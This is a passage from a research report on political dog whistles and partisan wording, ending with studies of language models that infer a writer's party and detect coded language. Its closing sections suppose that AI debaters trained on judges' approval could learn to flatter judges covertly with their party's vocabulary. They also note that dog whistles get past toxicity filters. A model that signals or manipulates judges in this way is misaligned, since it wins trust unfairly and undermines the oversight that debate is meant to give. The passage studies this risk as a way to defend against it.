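If both *k₁* and *k₂* are zero, the dealmaker loses nothing by copying the committed partisan. Such copying makes a phrase a weaker signal of party. In the invented figures from the start of the report, Republicans say "death tax" in 60% of mentions and Democrats in 15%, so the phrase raises the odds that its speaker is a Republican fourfold. If half the Democrats start talking like Republicans to win their trust, the Democratic rate rises to 37.5% and the phrase raises the odds only 1.6 times. If all Democrats do, the phrase doesn't change the odds.

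Real signals are often only partly informative. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied a standard model in which education signals ability to employers. When behaviour started out varied and successful strategies spread, signals seldom came to separate high-ability from low-ability workers perfectly. Mixed outcomes, in which the signal carried some information about ability, mattered more.

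Signals that take no effort to send can still be informative if few people have a reason to fake them. Most people who say "death tax" aren't pretending to belong to a political group, so a listener can learn something about their politics from the phrase. Signals can also be hard to fake because they require knowledge. Smaldino and colleagues compare some jokes to a digital signature, because making them proves that the speaker knows something only insiders know. This offers little protection against outsiders who have read a lot of what insiders write.

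A Republican who says "death tax" to a mixed audience loses trust among Democrats, which gives other Republicans some reason to believe she is one of them. A covert signal avoids some of that loss, so it is weaker evidence that a speaker who knows the code belongs to the group. An overt signal can carry just as little risk when the only listener is on the side it flatters, as when a debater knows the politics of the only judge. A careful judge should then give the signal little weight, though people who have learned to trust a way of speaking may not consider what the speaker risked by using it.

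## Dog whistles: coded phrases in political campaigns

"Dog whistle" is the usual name for a coded phrase in politics. Like other covert signals, a dog whistle is most useful when an open signal would put off many people in the politician's audience.

The term "dog whistle" came from polling. In 1988 Richard Morin, who ran polls for *The Washington Post*, described how small changes in a question could produce very different answers. He called this the "Dog Whistle Effect" because "respondents hear something in the question that researchers do not." The term later came to mean something politicians do to voters, usually on purpose. The linguist Kimberly Witten defines a dog whistle as coded speech with two plausible interpretations, delivered to a mixed audience in which some people don't know about the second. By that standard, the British Conservatives' 2005 election slogan, "Are you thinking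 what we're thinking?", failed as a dog whistle because it started a public argument about what the party meant.

### Dred Scott and a line from a hymn

In his 2004 re-election campaign, President George W. Bush criticised the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that no Black person could be an American citizen. Many viewers found this puzzling, since nobody in the election was defending slavery. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, explains that opponents of abortion often compare Dred Scott with *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that made abortion a constitutional right. Some cite Dred Scott as proof that the Court can make terrible mistakes that need overturning. Others say that the Court failed to recognise the humanity of enslaved people in one case and of the unborn in the other. Bush could therefore suggest to them that he wanted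 *Roe* overturned without mentioning abortion.

The comparison was in print by 2000, so politically active opponents of abortion could have known it. But Bush brought up Dred Scott while explaining what kind of judge he would appoint, and he may have meant it only as a standard example of a bad ruling. Saul's evidence is that the comparison is common among opponents of abortion. This shows that they could have understood the remark as a promise, but not how many did.

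The evidence is better for another of Bush's phrases. In his 2003 State of the Union speech, he said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. The phrase comes from a hymn about Christ, "There Is Power in the Blood". *Code words in political discourse* (Khoo, 2017) cites an experiment by the political scientist Bethany Albertson that tested how insiders and outsiders respond to the phrase.

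Participants watched a video of a fictional candidate for Congress whose speech ended with either the hymn phrase, an openly religious line, or a line with no religious content. The two samples were 402 Pentecostals and 783 people from the general public. The main analysis included only the Pentecostals who knew the phrase and the members of the public who did not. The table gives their average ratings on five-point scales.

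| Audience | Rating | No religious content | Hymn phrase | Openly religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals | First impression | 3.47 | 3.94 | 3.73 |
| Pentecostals | Likelihood of voting for him | 3.27 | 3.51 | 3.42 |
| General public | First impression | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| General public | Likelihood of voting for him | 3.35 | 3.21 | 3.03 |

The hymn phrase improved Pentecostals' impression of the candidate but hardly changed the public's. The openly religious line also helped him with Pentecostals, but it hurt him with the public, whose reactions depended on whether they disliked religious talk in politics.

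The results for voting are less clear. The differences among Pentecostals narrowly missed statistical significance, and the evidence was even weaker when the analysis included those who didn't know the phrase. The public was also slightly less willing to vote for the candidate after the hymn phrase than after the line with no religious content. That difference could be due to chance, but it leaves open whether some outsiders noticed the code.

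The coded phrase does not seem to have hurt the candidate with insiders, who rated him at least as highly for the hymn phrase as for the open appeal. But in van der Does and colleagues' Twitter experiment, people liked their own side's covert tweets less often than its overt ones. The results may differ because believers find a hymn they have sung since childhood unusually easy to recognise.

### "Inner city" and racial attitudes

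Political scientists and commentators have long described phrases such as "law and order", "states' rights" and "inner city" as covert racist codes, according to Quaranto's *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*. "Inner city" literally means a poor, crowded central part of a large city, but many Americans assume its residents are Black.

Saul describes a 2005 experiment in which Hurwitz and Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on new prisons or on antipoverty programmes to prevent crime. Half the participants read that the prisons would hold "violent criminals", and the other half read "violent inner city criminals". Only the phrase "inner city" differed between the two versions. All the participants had already answered questions about racial stereotypes and about whether the justice system treats Black people fairly.

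With the first wording, racial attitudes had no relationship to people's answers. With the second, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people and thought the system fair were more likely to choose prisons, and people with the opposite views were more likely to reject them. Researchers call this racial priming. If *r* measures how negative a person's racial attitudes are and *y* is that person's support for prisons, the average relationship can be written as

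*y = a + b·r*

Priming is an increase in *b*, the weight that racial attitudes carry in the decision, and it need not change average opinion. As an invented example, suppose half of an audience has negative racial attitudes, and 50% of each half would choose prisons. If the phrase "inner city" raises that share to 65% in the half with negative attitudes and lowers it to 35% in the other, the overall figure is still 50%. A speaker would gain nothing by using the phrase with the whole audience, but could gain a good deal by using it with only one half.

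In a 2007 experiment by White, which Khoo describes, participants read a news story about two congressmen debating welfare reform. Depending on the version, the Democrat defended food stamps as a safety net for many "African American", "inner city", "poor" or "American" families. Among white participants, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. In that version, the most prejudiced were less than half as likely as the least prejudiced to support more spending.

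The phrase therefore brought out racial prejudice more than an open reference to race did. It also worked against the congressman who used it, since he wanted people to support food stamps. Readers could react to the phrase as code even though he had no apparent reason to use it that way.

These two experiments measured opinions about prisons and food stamps, not about the speaker. They are strong evidence that a coded phrase can change which attitudes people draw on when answering a question, which is a kind of framing effect. They don't show that listeners recognised the speaker as a member of their own group. Albertson's experiment comes closer to showing that, because participants rated the candidate himself.

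### A slogan whose meaning is in dispute

Critics also accuse the left of using coded language. Supporters of the Palestinian cause chant "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free." The slogan refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean Sea, which includes all of Israel. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, interprets the slogan as a call to remove the Jewish state. Rashida Tlaib, a Palestinian-American Democrat in Congress, describes it as an aspirational call for freedom, human rights and peaceful coexistence.

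Geography supports the first reading, as do Arabic versions that reportedly end "Palestine is Arab". Testimony from people who use the slogan supports the second. The scholar Maha Nassar says that most Palestinians who use it are expressing their personal ties to the land and their national rights there. Neither kind of evidence settles what a given speaker means. The slogan doesn't specify what kind of government a free Palestine would have, and someone who did want Israel destroyed might deny it.

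The slogan fits the definition of a dog whistle poorly, because opponents often hear a more hostile message in it than supporters do. It also signals identity openly, since both sides can tell roughly where someone who chants it stands, though they disagree about what else it means.

People sometimes infer more from what their own side's politicians say, as in the experiment on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris that Dolan reports. Its 120 participants judged the implied meanings of ordinary understatements, such as "likely" implying "likely, but not certain". The experiment did not test whether people hear a threat in an opponent's slogan.

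### How the further message gets through

Researchers who agree that a phrase is a dog whistle may still disagree about how it works. The coded message may be a convention, part of what the phrase means to people who know it. The philosopher Jason Stanley developed this idea for political words by distinguishing what a speaker asserts from what the speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "John stopped smoking" asserts that he doesn't smoke now and takes for granted that he used to. Stanley argues that when news media repeatedly pair the word "welfare" with pictures of Black people in cities, the idea that Black people are lazy becomes part of the word's background meaning.

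Khoo replies that speakers cannot cancel background meaning of this sort. "John stopped smoking, and he never smoked" is a contradiction. But a speaker can say "Food stamp programmes help many inner city families, most of whom are white" without contradicting herself, even if her listeners think she is wrong. Khoo concludes that race is not part of what "inner city" means.

A convention seems more plausible for the hymn phrase, which believers learn in church. But when Saul presented her work to American audiences, Christians disagreed about what Bush meant, so if there is a convention, insiders don't agree on what it is. Some thought Bush was attributing the power of Christ to the American people, while others thought this reading would make the sentence heretical.

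Khoo's own account needs no hidden meaning. The listener combines what the speaker says with something she already believes:

1. The speaker says that food stamps mainly help people in the inner city.
2. The listener believes that people in the inner city are mostly poor and Black.
3. She infers, perhaps without noticing, that food stamps mainly help poor Black people.

The speaker may intend this inference or be unaware of it, which would explain how White's congressman could trigger it while defending food stamps. Synonyms appear to pose a problem for this account. If the effect comes from beliefs about the place, "densely populated, high-crime urban areas" should have the same effect as "inner city". Khoo answers that people can believe something about a place when they think of it under one name but not under another. That may well be true, but it makes the account harder to test, because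 any experimental result would fit it.

Henderson and McCready's *Signaling without Saying* starts with the speaker, treating dog whistles mainly as carriers of social meaning, the kind of information an accent gives about a person. The speaker's choice of words suggests a persona, meaning a recognisable social type such as a devout evangelical. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. ideology and trust*, divides dog whistles into two types. An identifying dog whistle need only signal the persona covertly. An enriching dog whistle also has a fuller meaning, which only listeners who recognise the persona can work out.

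"Wonder-working power" seems to be an example of the identifying type, since believers who disagree about the theology can still recognise that the speaker knows their hymns. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) illustrates the enriching type with "cosmopolitan". Listeners who recognise the speaker's persona take the word to mean Jewish, while others hear only its ordinary meaning. The paper also tests automatic detection of such phrases.

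Khoo can explain the identifying type because he allows the listener's belief to be about the phrase itself. A religious listener who thinks that only churchgoers say "wonder-working power" will infer that the speaker is a churchgoer. The two accounts then differ mainly in emphasis. Henderson and McCready make the speaker's identity central to every dog whistle, whereas Khoo treats it as one of many things a listener might infer.

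Saul thinks dog whistles work in two different ways. An overt dog whistle sends insiders a message they consciously understand, as the remark about Dred Scott may have done. A covert one affects people who don't notice it. Her labels are easy to misread because an overt dog whistle, in her sense, is a covert signal. *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) uses the clearer name "overt code".

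Saul counts "inner city" as a covert dog whistle. In her view, the phrase brings the listener's existing racial attitudes to mind rather than conveying a particular claim, and those attitudes then affect a decision they would not otherwise have influenced. This fits the prison experiment, in which the phrase pushed people with different attitudes in opposite directions. If the phrase's meaning included an insult to Black people, it would be harder to explain why it made anyone less willing to build prisons. Saul admits that racial liberals may have become less willing because they noticed the euphemism and reacted against it.

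### When someone points the phrase out

The accounts differ most in their predictions about what happens after a journalist or an opponent tells the audience about a dog whistle. The table lists these predictions.

| Account | What produces the effect | What should happen once the audience is told |
|---|---|---|
| Convention (Stanley) | Background meaning of the phrase | The message remains, and the speaker can't cancel it, but listeners can now object to it |
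| Inference (Khoo) | Beliefs that listeners already hold | Listeners may still draw the inference, but they find it harder to give an innocent reason for acting on it |
| Persona (Henderson and McCready) | What the phrase reveals about the speaker | Outsiders learn to recognise the speaker's group, and insiders still do |
| Unnoticed effect (Saul) | Attitudes that the phrase brings to mind | The effect weakens even among people whom it had moved |

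The best-known evidence comes from the 1988 presidential election. William Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts, escaped during a weekend release and attacked a white couple in their home. The state's governor, Michael Dukakis, had supported the release programme and was the Democratic candidate against George H. W. Bush. Bush's campaign made Horton a central issue and called him "Willie", a name he did not use. An advertisement showed his photograph and never mentioned race. Dukakis, who had led the polls, fell behind. In October the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist, and Dukakis recovered some ground but lost the election.

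Poll movements late in a campaign have many possible causes. Saul puts more weight on survey data analysed by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg. The more voters had been exposed to the Horton story, the more closely their racial resentment predicted support for Bush. This relationship began to weaken as soon as Jackson made his accusation. Racial resentment did not rise with exposure, so the advertisement seems to have made existing resentment matter more to voters' choices.

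Saul would expect this, but Khoo can explain it too. Some voters may have noticed the racial message from the start and relied on being able to say they were worried about crime. Jackson's accusation would have made that excuse less convincing. The case also provides little evidence about wording, since viewers learned from the photograph that Horton was Black.

Anyone who objects to a dog whistle has to identify the phrase, and repeating it might do harm. Khoo considers an alternative to his own inference-based account: "inner city" calls race to mind by automatic association, whatever the sentence says. He suggests testing the two accounts by having White's congressman complain that his colleagues talk about the "inner city" to scare voters. If the phrase works by association, the complaint should prime racial attitudes just as the original speech did, but if it works by inference, it shouldn't,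 because the congressman has not said that food stamps go to the inner city. Khoo thinks there is too little evidence to decide. The answer matters for AI debate, where a debater who objects to an opponent's wording will usually have to quote it.

A coded phrase can also lose its effect on listeners without anyone accusing the speaker. Saul describes an experiment, published in 2002, in which Valentino and colleagues showed people versions of an advertisement for George W. Bush that criticised wasteful government spending. When the pictures matched racial stereotypes, racial resentment more strongly influenced which candidate people preferred. This effect largely disappeared when the pictures contradicted the stereotypes, for example by showing Black families as the script praised hard-working Americans.

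The same experiment shows how easily researchers can overcount dog whistles. Racial resentment also mattered more after people saw a version with neutral pictures, such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty. Saul concludes that talk of government spending has become a covert dog whistle, but the comparison group saw a nonpolitical advertisement. The Bush advertisement attacked Democrats by name, so it may have made people think about party, and Republicans score higher on racial resentment. A political advertisement on a subject with no racial history would have been a better comparison.

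### Do open racial appeals still fail?

Mendelberg's book *The Race Card* (2001) explains why politicians might speak in code. Before the 1930s, she argues, American politicians could express racist views openly. By the end of the 1960s, most white voters had accepted what she calls the norm of racial equality and no longer wanted to think of themselves as racist, although many still resented Black people. These voters reject an explicit racial appeal because it makes them aware of the norm. An implicit appeal activates their resentment without making them aware of it. Her experiments supported this argument. Racial resentment was closely related to people's policy preferences after they saw an implicitly racial advertisement, but unrelated after they saw an explicit one.

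Saul doubts that the norm of racial equality ever prohibited much. She thinks it ruled out slurs, legal segregation and claims of genetic inferiority, but let politicians blame poverty on Black culture. This affects what counts as an explicit appeal. The phrase "African American families" in White's story named a group without insulting it, so his results cannot show how voters would react to open hostility.

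Huber and Lapinski challenged Mendelberg's conclusion in 2006. In their experiments, people tended to reject explicit appeals, but implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at bringing racial resentment into people's opinions. If so, people can dislike a message and still be affected by it, and a politician might gain less from coded language than Mendelberg thought.

Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek reported in 2018 that explicit racial appeals no longer fail as they once did. O'Donnell (2020) argues in *When Code Words Aren't Coded* that the usual picture, in which politicians rely on code to send racial messages, cannot explain why openly racist statements now succeed in mainstream politics. When Saul first drafted her paper, she thought that a racial dog whistle would fail if its audience recognised it as racist, but after Trump's election she was "not at all convinced" of this.

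The findings need not conflict if the norm has weakened since Mendelberg collected her data. A weaker norm would also make exposure a less reliable remedy, because Jackson's accusation could change votes only if voters minded supporting a racist campaign. Exposure may still work where the norm is stronger, or where the code conceals something else that the audience dislikes. In Albertson's experiment, the open appeal to religion still reduced the candidate's support among outsiders.

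### Deniability and intent

Plausible deniability is the speaker's ability to reject an implied message without obviously lying. The Philosophers' Magazine explains how inference makes this possible. If someone says that John went outside without an umbrella, a listener who knows it is raining will infer that John got wet. The speaker has not said so, and can reject the assumption behind the inference. In the same way, a politician who complains about laziness in the inner city can say he never claimed its residents were Black.

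In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", in which generations of men did not value work. Barbara Lee, a Democratic colleague, called this "a thinly veiled racial attack" and said that "inner city" and "culture" were code words for "black". Ryan replied that the remark had nothing to do with race and that he was also talking about rural poverty. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the words "in our inner cities in particular", but that does not prove he meant them as a coded reference to race.

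Listeners also benefit from deniability. In Khoo's reading of Mendelberg, someone who opposes food stamps out of racial prejudice can tell others and herself that she is worried about the cost. She could not use that explanation if a politician stated the racial argument openly.

A single phrase rarely proves intent, because people who mean nothing by it use it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of politicians who talk about urban crime want to appeal to racial prejudice. They say "inner city" in 60% of their speeches on the subject, and the others do so in 30%. After hearing the phrase once, a listener should believe that the speaker intends a racial appeal with probability

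*(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.18*

Hearing the phrase has nearly doubled the probability that the speaker intends the coded meaning, but innocent use is still much more likely. Hearing it in five speeches adds less evidence than it seems to, because a politician who uses the phrase from habit will use it every time.

Many people also pass on dog whistles unwittingly. The Horton advertisement first ran briefly in a small area, and most voters saw it because news programmes replayed it in reports on crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls these replays "amplifier dogwhistles". She also imagines a left-wing candidate who is puzzled by an opponent's attack on Dred Scott but joins in to avoid seeming soft on slavery. Some listeners would wrongly conclude that this candidate opposes abortion too.

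Critics who look for codes can find them almost anywhere. In 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* ran a light-hearted article asking whether Barack Obama was too thin to be elected president. The commentator Timothy Noah called it a racist dog whistle, arguing that white readers who thought about Obama's appearance would think about his skin color. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that interpreting messages this way lets a critic attribute any message to anyone. It also makes true accusations easier to dismiss.

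*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes dog whistles in terms of sensitivity and specificity, which doctors use to describe medical tests. A sensitive dog whistle reaches most of the people it is meant for, and a specific one reaches few others. Deniability depends largely on specificity, and it tends to disappear as outsiders learn the code. But even when everybody knows that a phrase can be a dog whistle, they can't tell from the phrase alone whether a particular speaker meant it as one.

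Evidence that a politician intended a phrase as code has to come from outside the statement itself. In a 1981 interview, the Republican strategist Lee Atwater described how Southern politicians had moved from open racial slurs in 1954 to "forced busing" and "states' rights" by 1968, because the slurs had begun to backfire. His account is good evidence that some campaigns chose such phrases to replace slurs, though he also suggested that language this abstract meant race was fading as an issue. The interview doesn't establish what any one politician meant by "states' rights".

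Comparing what a politician says to different audiences can help show whether a phrase is coded. A politician who says "inner city" out of habit should use it with every audience, while one who uses it as a code has reason to drop it in front of people who would object. In a 1981 congressional race in Mississippi, the Democrat Wayne Dowdy directed his appeals in support of the Voting Rights Act at Black voters, which attracted attention only late in the campaign. He did not need a code because he could choose who heard him, but a comparison of his speeches could have revealed this targeting.

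## Language models that recognise and reproduce partisan wording

A language model learns by predicting text from a vast collection of writing, much of it by committed Republicans and Democrats, and may pick up both parties' vocabularies. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* by asking two models to guess people's party from what they had written online.

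### Guessing a writer's party

The posts came from two websites. On one of them, Debate.org, pairs of users argued for and against a proposition. The 3,511 users who gave their party as Republican or Democratic had written 22,265 arguments in 23 categories, from politics to music.

Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred it from participation in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. From each forum, they randomly picked 1,000 people whose comments there had earned approval from other members. They then collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments from the rest of Reddit and joined the comments each person had made in the same forum into a single text.

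To check these labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessed each writer's party. They were right 85% of the time on average and 92% by majority vote, so the labels seem sound. But the models' accuracy should not be compared with the 85%, because the models predicted party from comments that people made outside those forums, which is harder.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Neither had special training for the task. For each text, each model named a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

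Lee and colleagues measured success with the F1 score. Let *P* be the share of people the model calls Republican who really are Republicans, and *R* the share of all Republicans whom the model calls Republican. The score for Republicans is

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

The overall score is the average of the model's F1 scores for Republicans and Democrats. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. A model that called everyone a Democrat would be right about half the time but would score only 0.33, because its F1 for Republicans would be zero. If the parties are the same size and the model makes the same number of mistakes about each, the score equals the share of correct guesses.

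Single texts gave the models little information. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. But the models' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts it was least confident about, and scored above 0.8 on those it was most confident about.

This makes it useful to pool several texts by the same person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels three of a user's texts Democratic with confidence 1 and two Republican with confidence 4. A majority vote classifies the user as a Democrat. Weighting each vote by its confidence classifies the user as a Republican, by 8 to 3. Lee and colleagues usually got the best results from a third method, which counts only the labels that share the highest confidence rating among that user's texts. The table gives GPT-4o's scores, with any pooled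 texts combined by this third method.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A user's non-political texts, pooled | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political texts | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| A user's political texts, pooled | 0.750 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o could name the party of about four in five Reddit users from texts labelled non-political. The label was loose, because GPT-4o had sorted the forums by their descriptions and put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society and r/climateskeptics under science. Lee and colleagues then trained a separate program to find and remove texts that resembled political ones, and tested GPT-4o again on half of the users. Its score on Reddit was 0.722, still well above chance.

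Pooling helps mainly by letting the model ignore uninformative texts. On the filtered Reddit texts, majority voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.578 to 0.613. If a model is right about 60% of single texts and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 17 texts should be right about 80% of the time. GPT-4o may default to one party when a text is uninformative, in which case adding more such texts would push its guesses for all users towards that party.

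Older methods can find much of the same signal in a single text. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in other Debate.org texts scored 0.612 on non-political texts, almost the same as GPT-4o. But some users wrote many of the texts, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise individuals. When Lee and colleagues limited each user to ten texts, the classifier's score fell to 0.577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly to 0.628.

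GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024. Developers have since released much more capable models, which would probably do better, though Lee and colleagues did not test any. Their results may also overstate how well models do with ordinary people, because everyone in the study had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum. The models' training data may have included some of the answers, since the Debate.org data, including users' parties, were public years before the models appeared. This is less of a concern for the Reddit comments, which the researchers collected in or after September 2024.

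### Which words gave people away

To find out which words carried the signal, Lee and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's average confidence, for each word in a category, over all the texts that contained it. The average was low for words such as "penny" in economics, "foods" in health and "car" in discussions of cars, and much higher for "tax", "abortion" and "climate".

Some of the high-confidence words were cultural references with no obvious political meaning, including "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats used "Taylor Swift" much more than Republicans did in discussions of music, and "EV" and "Rivian", a maker of electric vehicles, much more in discussions of cars. Like "death tax", these words help identify a speaker's party, but they reflect which things people mention rather than which name they choose for the same thing.

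Other high-confidence words, such as "abortion" in health and "minimum wage" in economics, were about equally common in both parties. Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses the context around a word as well as how often each party says it. That fits the finding that left-leaning and right-leaning forums use "radicals" alongside different words. Another, simpler explanation is that people who write about abortion usually say what they think of it.

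Users' opinions, rather than their wording, could also explain much of the study's main result. On Debate.org, GPT-4o identified users' parties almost as well from their arguments about religion (0.742) as from those about politics (0.750). Someone who argues that the Bible should guide the law reveals a good deal about their politics, whatever words they use.

The study therefore shows that a model can infer a writer's party from opinions, interests and wording combined, but it does not isolate the effect of wording. The word-level averages don't isolate it either, since "Tesla" could score highly just because it tends to appear in texts that reveal the writer's party in other ways. A more direct test would give the model the same argument twice, changing only "estate tax" to "death tax", and measure how much its prediction changed.

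### Recognising coded language

Researchers have tested more directly whether models know what particular coded words mean, mostly using the language of hate groups. For *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to explain them. GPT-3 gave the coded meaning in 8.5% of its answers when they asked only what a term meant, and in 54.3% when they defined "dog whistle" and asked what the term "secretly" meant.

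GPT-3 may have learned more coded meanings than the low figure suggests. "Worldly" is a correct answer to the question of what "cosmopolitan" means, and a model could give that answer even if it had also learned the coded meaning. The wording of the question also matters for AI debate, because a judge model that could explain a dog whistle when asked might still fail to detect one in the middle of an argument.

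GPT-3 was better at recognising and producing dog whistles from mainstream politics than those from the internet. Across all versions of the question, it gave the coded meaning in 56% of answers about terms that politicians might use and 29% of answers about online slang. When asked for examples of dog whistles, it produced 69% of the political terms in the glossary but only 13% of the online ones.

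In a test on a few real messages, GPT-4 correctly explained "inner city" in Paul Ryan's remark about a "tailspin of culture". It also detected covert white supremacy in "did you see Kyle?", but made up a false explanation. White supremacists use the phrase because "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil".

Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's knowledge of dog whistles came from its training data, perhaps from articles that expose particular phrases. If so, models would best know the codes that outsiders have already discovered. Those codes are the least useful to a debater who wants to signal covertly, since an opponent could explain them to the judge.

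Later work suggests that models can also learn a code from seeing it in use. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. They asked experts whether seeing someone use a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that the person belonged to the group. A partisan phrase is diagnostic if it passes the same test. The experts said yes for 1,401 of 3,050 candidate words from Incels and 399 of 3,050 from Stormfront.

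Seven language models then classified the same words. The best, Llama-3.3, reached an F1 score of 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. The Incels score was higher partly because Incels users build many words from the same few pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which make the words easy to spot. Without those words, the best score for Incels fell to 0.71.

The models defined terms much better when given example posts. Llama-3.3 defined 45% of the Incels terms correctly when given only the word and an explanation of in-group language, and 90% when given fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word. With the same instructions and number of posts, it correctly defined only 74% of the Stormfront terms, many of which are acronyms or symbols whose meaning is hard to work out from context. Examples can also mislead a model. "Apache" refers to a transphobic joke, but in all ten example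 posts it meant a real helicopter.

A debater with access to a community's posts could therefore learn many of its words even if no one had written an article about them, and so could an opponent or judge with the same access. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) improved three models' detection of coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky by including in their instructions a list of the ways people disguise meanings. The people who wrote those posts were trying to avoid moderators, not to signal a party.

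*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) covers how to tell coded uses of a term from ordinary ones, and *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) covers how to find dog whistles that nobody has listed yet.

Automated safeguards tend to react less to coded wording than to open hostility. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic language, rated hateful sentences as much less toxic when a dog whistle replaced the targeted group's name. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, found that ten newer models gave harmful replies about four times as often to prompts with dog whistles as to prompts with openly offensive terms. A filter that looks for offensive language would therefore do a poor job of keeping coded appeals out of a debate.

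None of these tests used ordinary party vocabulary. Models can probably recognise phrases such as "death tax" at least as well as extremist slang, since both the phrases and discussions of them are common in news and politics.

### A model-written dictionary of partisan usage

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Dictionary*, used a language model to describe how Republicans and Democrats use the same words. They wanted to help journalists avoid terms that carry an unintended message for one side. The printed version covers 796 terms. A program selected words and phrases that both parties used often on Twitter during the 2020 election, but at clearly different rates or with clearly different feeling. An editor set the thresholds for this selection by hand.

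An online version lets people look up other terms and suggests alternative terms. It takes up to 50 tweets containing the term from one party's supporters and has OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise how they use it, then does the same for the other party. It doesn't give the model the party's name, so the model cannot simply repeat a stereotype about a named party, although it may well infer the party from the tweets.

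The dictionary shows that even a fairly old model can turn examples of partisan usage into a readable guide. Because the tweets supply the evidence, it does not test what the model already knew. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate the summaries are. Their only evaluation was an interview with one journalist, who found the statistics and summaries helpful and relied on the original tweets to check them.

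A debater in an AI debate could use a guide like this to find phrases that a Republican or Democratic judge would prefer, and a developer could use it to replace those phrases with neutral ones before the judge sees them. Both would need newer examples, since these tweets date from 2020.

### How partisan wording could appear without a plan

A model acting as a debater might use partisan phrases even if neither it nor its developers intended to signal anything. This could happen in at least three ways. All are conjectures, though there is evidence for parts of them.

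**Arguing for a side.** People who want to abolish the estate tax wrote most of the arguments for abolishing it, and many of them call it the "death tax". A model that has learned to continue text in a likely way may reproduce their vocabulary along with their arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans wrote 90% of the text in favour of abolition and 10% of the text against it. As in the example at the start of the report, they say "death tax" in 60% of mentions and Democrats do so in 15%. A model that copied these rates would say "death tax" in

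*0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.15 ≈ 56%*

of mentions when arguing for abolition, and in about 20% when arguing against it. Later training in neutral language could shrink the gap.

The evidence from Congress makes this plausible, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested it by having a model argue an assigned side and counting its partisan phrases. If the effect exists, it would not always help the debater, because the wording would match the position being defended. A debater arguing for abolition before a Democratic judge would tend to use the phrase she trusts less.

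A model may adapt its wording to a reader's politics, which requires it to infer those politics and then change its words accordingly. Lee and colleagues provide good evidence that models can infer people's politics, at least for people who have written a good deal, but they did not test whether models then change their wording. In related work, Carro and colleagues found that models tended to choose the side that suited a judge's described character, but this concerns which position a model takes, not how it words a fixed position.

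A model could produce the same result by copying the judge's words, without inferring her party. If a judge asks about "undocumented immigrants", the model may use that term just because it appeared in the question. To rule this out, an experimenter could have the judge reveal her politics only through unrelated remarks, such as a fondness for electric cars, and then ask a neutrally worded question about the estate tax. If the model's choice between "death tax" and "estate tax" depended on those remarks, it would have to be using a link between the judge's interests and the parties' vocabularies.

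**Training on approval.** If judges are more likely to side with a debater who uses their party's words, then training a debater to win will make those words more common. In a simple version, let *u* be the probability that a debater says "death tax" instead of "estate tax", and let *W₁* and *W₀* be its chances of winning with each. Training adjusts an internal number *θ*, which sets *u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))*. When *θ* increases slightly, the debater's average chance of winning changes at the rate

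*u(1 − u)(W₁ − W₀)*

Training adjusts *θ* to increase the chance of winning, so "death tax" becomes more common whenever *W₁* is greater than *W₀*, whether the advantage comes from framing or from the identity signal.

The factor *u(1 − u)* is close to zero when the debater almost never uses a phrase, because training cannot reward words that the debater doesn't produce. Arguing from partisan sources could lead the debater to start using the phrase, and approval could then lead it to use the phrase regularly.

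The result also depends on who the judges are. Partisan wording seems to lose more trust among opponents than it gains among allies, so training with an even mix of Republican and Democratic judges could make *W₁* smaller than *W₀* and lead the debater to drop the phrase. But mixing judges is a good safeguard only if the debater knows little about each one, because a debater who can tell them apart could learn to say "death tax" to Republicans and "estate tax" to Democrats.

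The experiments by Walker and colleagues support the idea that judges might reward their own side's wording, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that a model could learn coded language from such rewards. Neither involved training a debater to see whether this happens.

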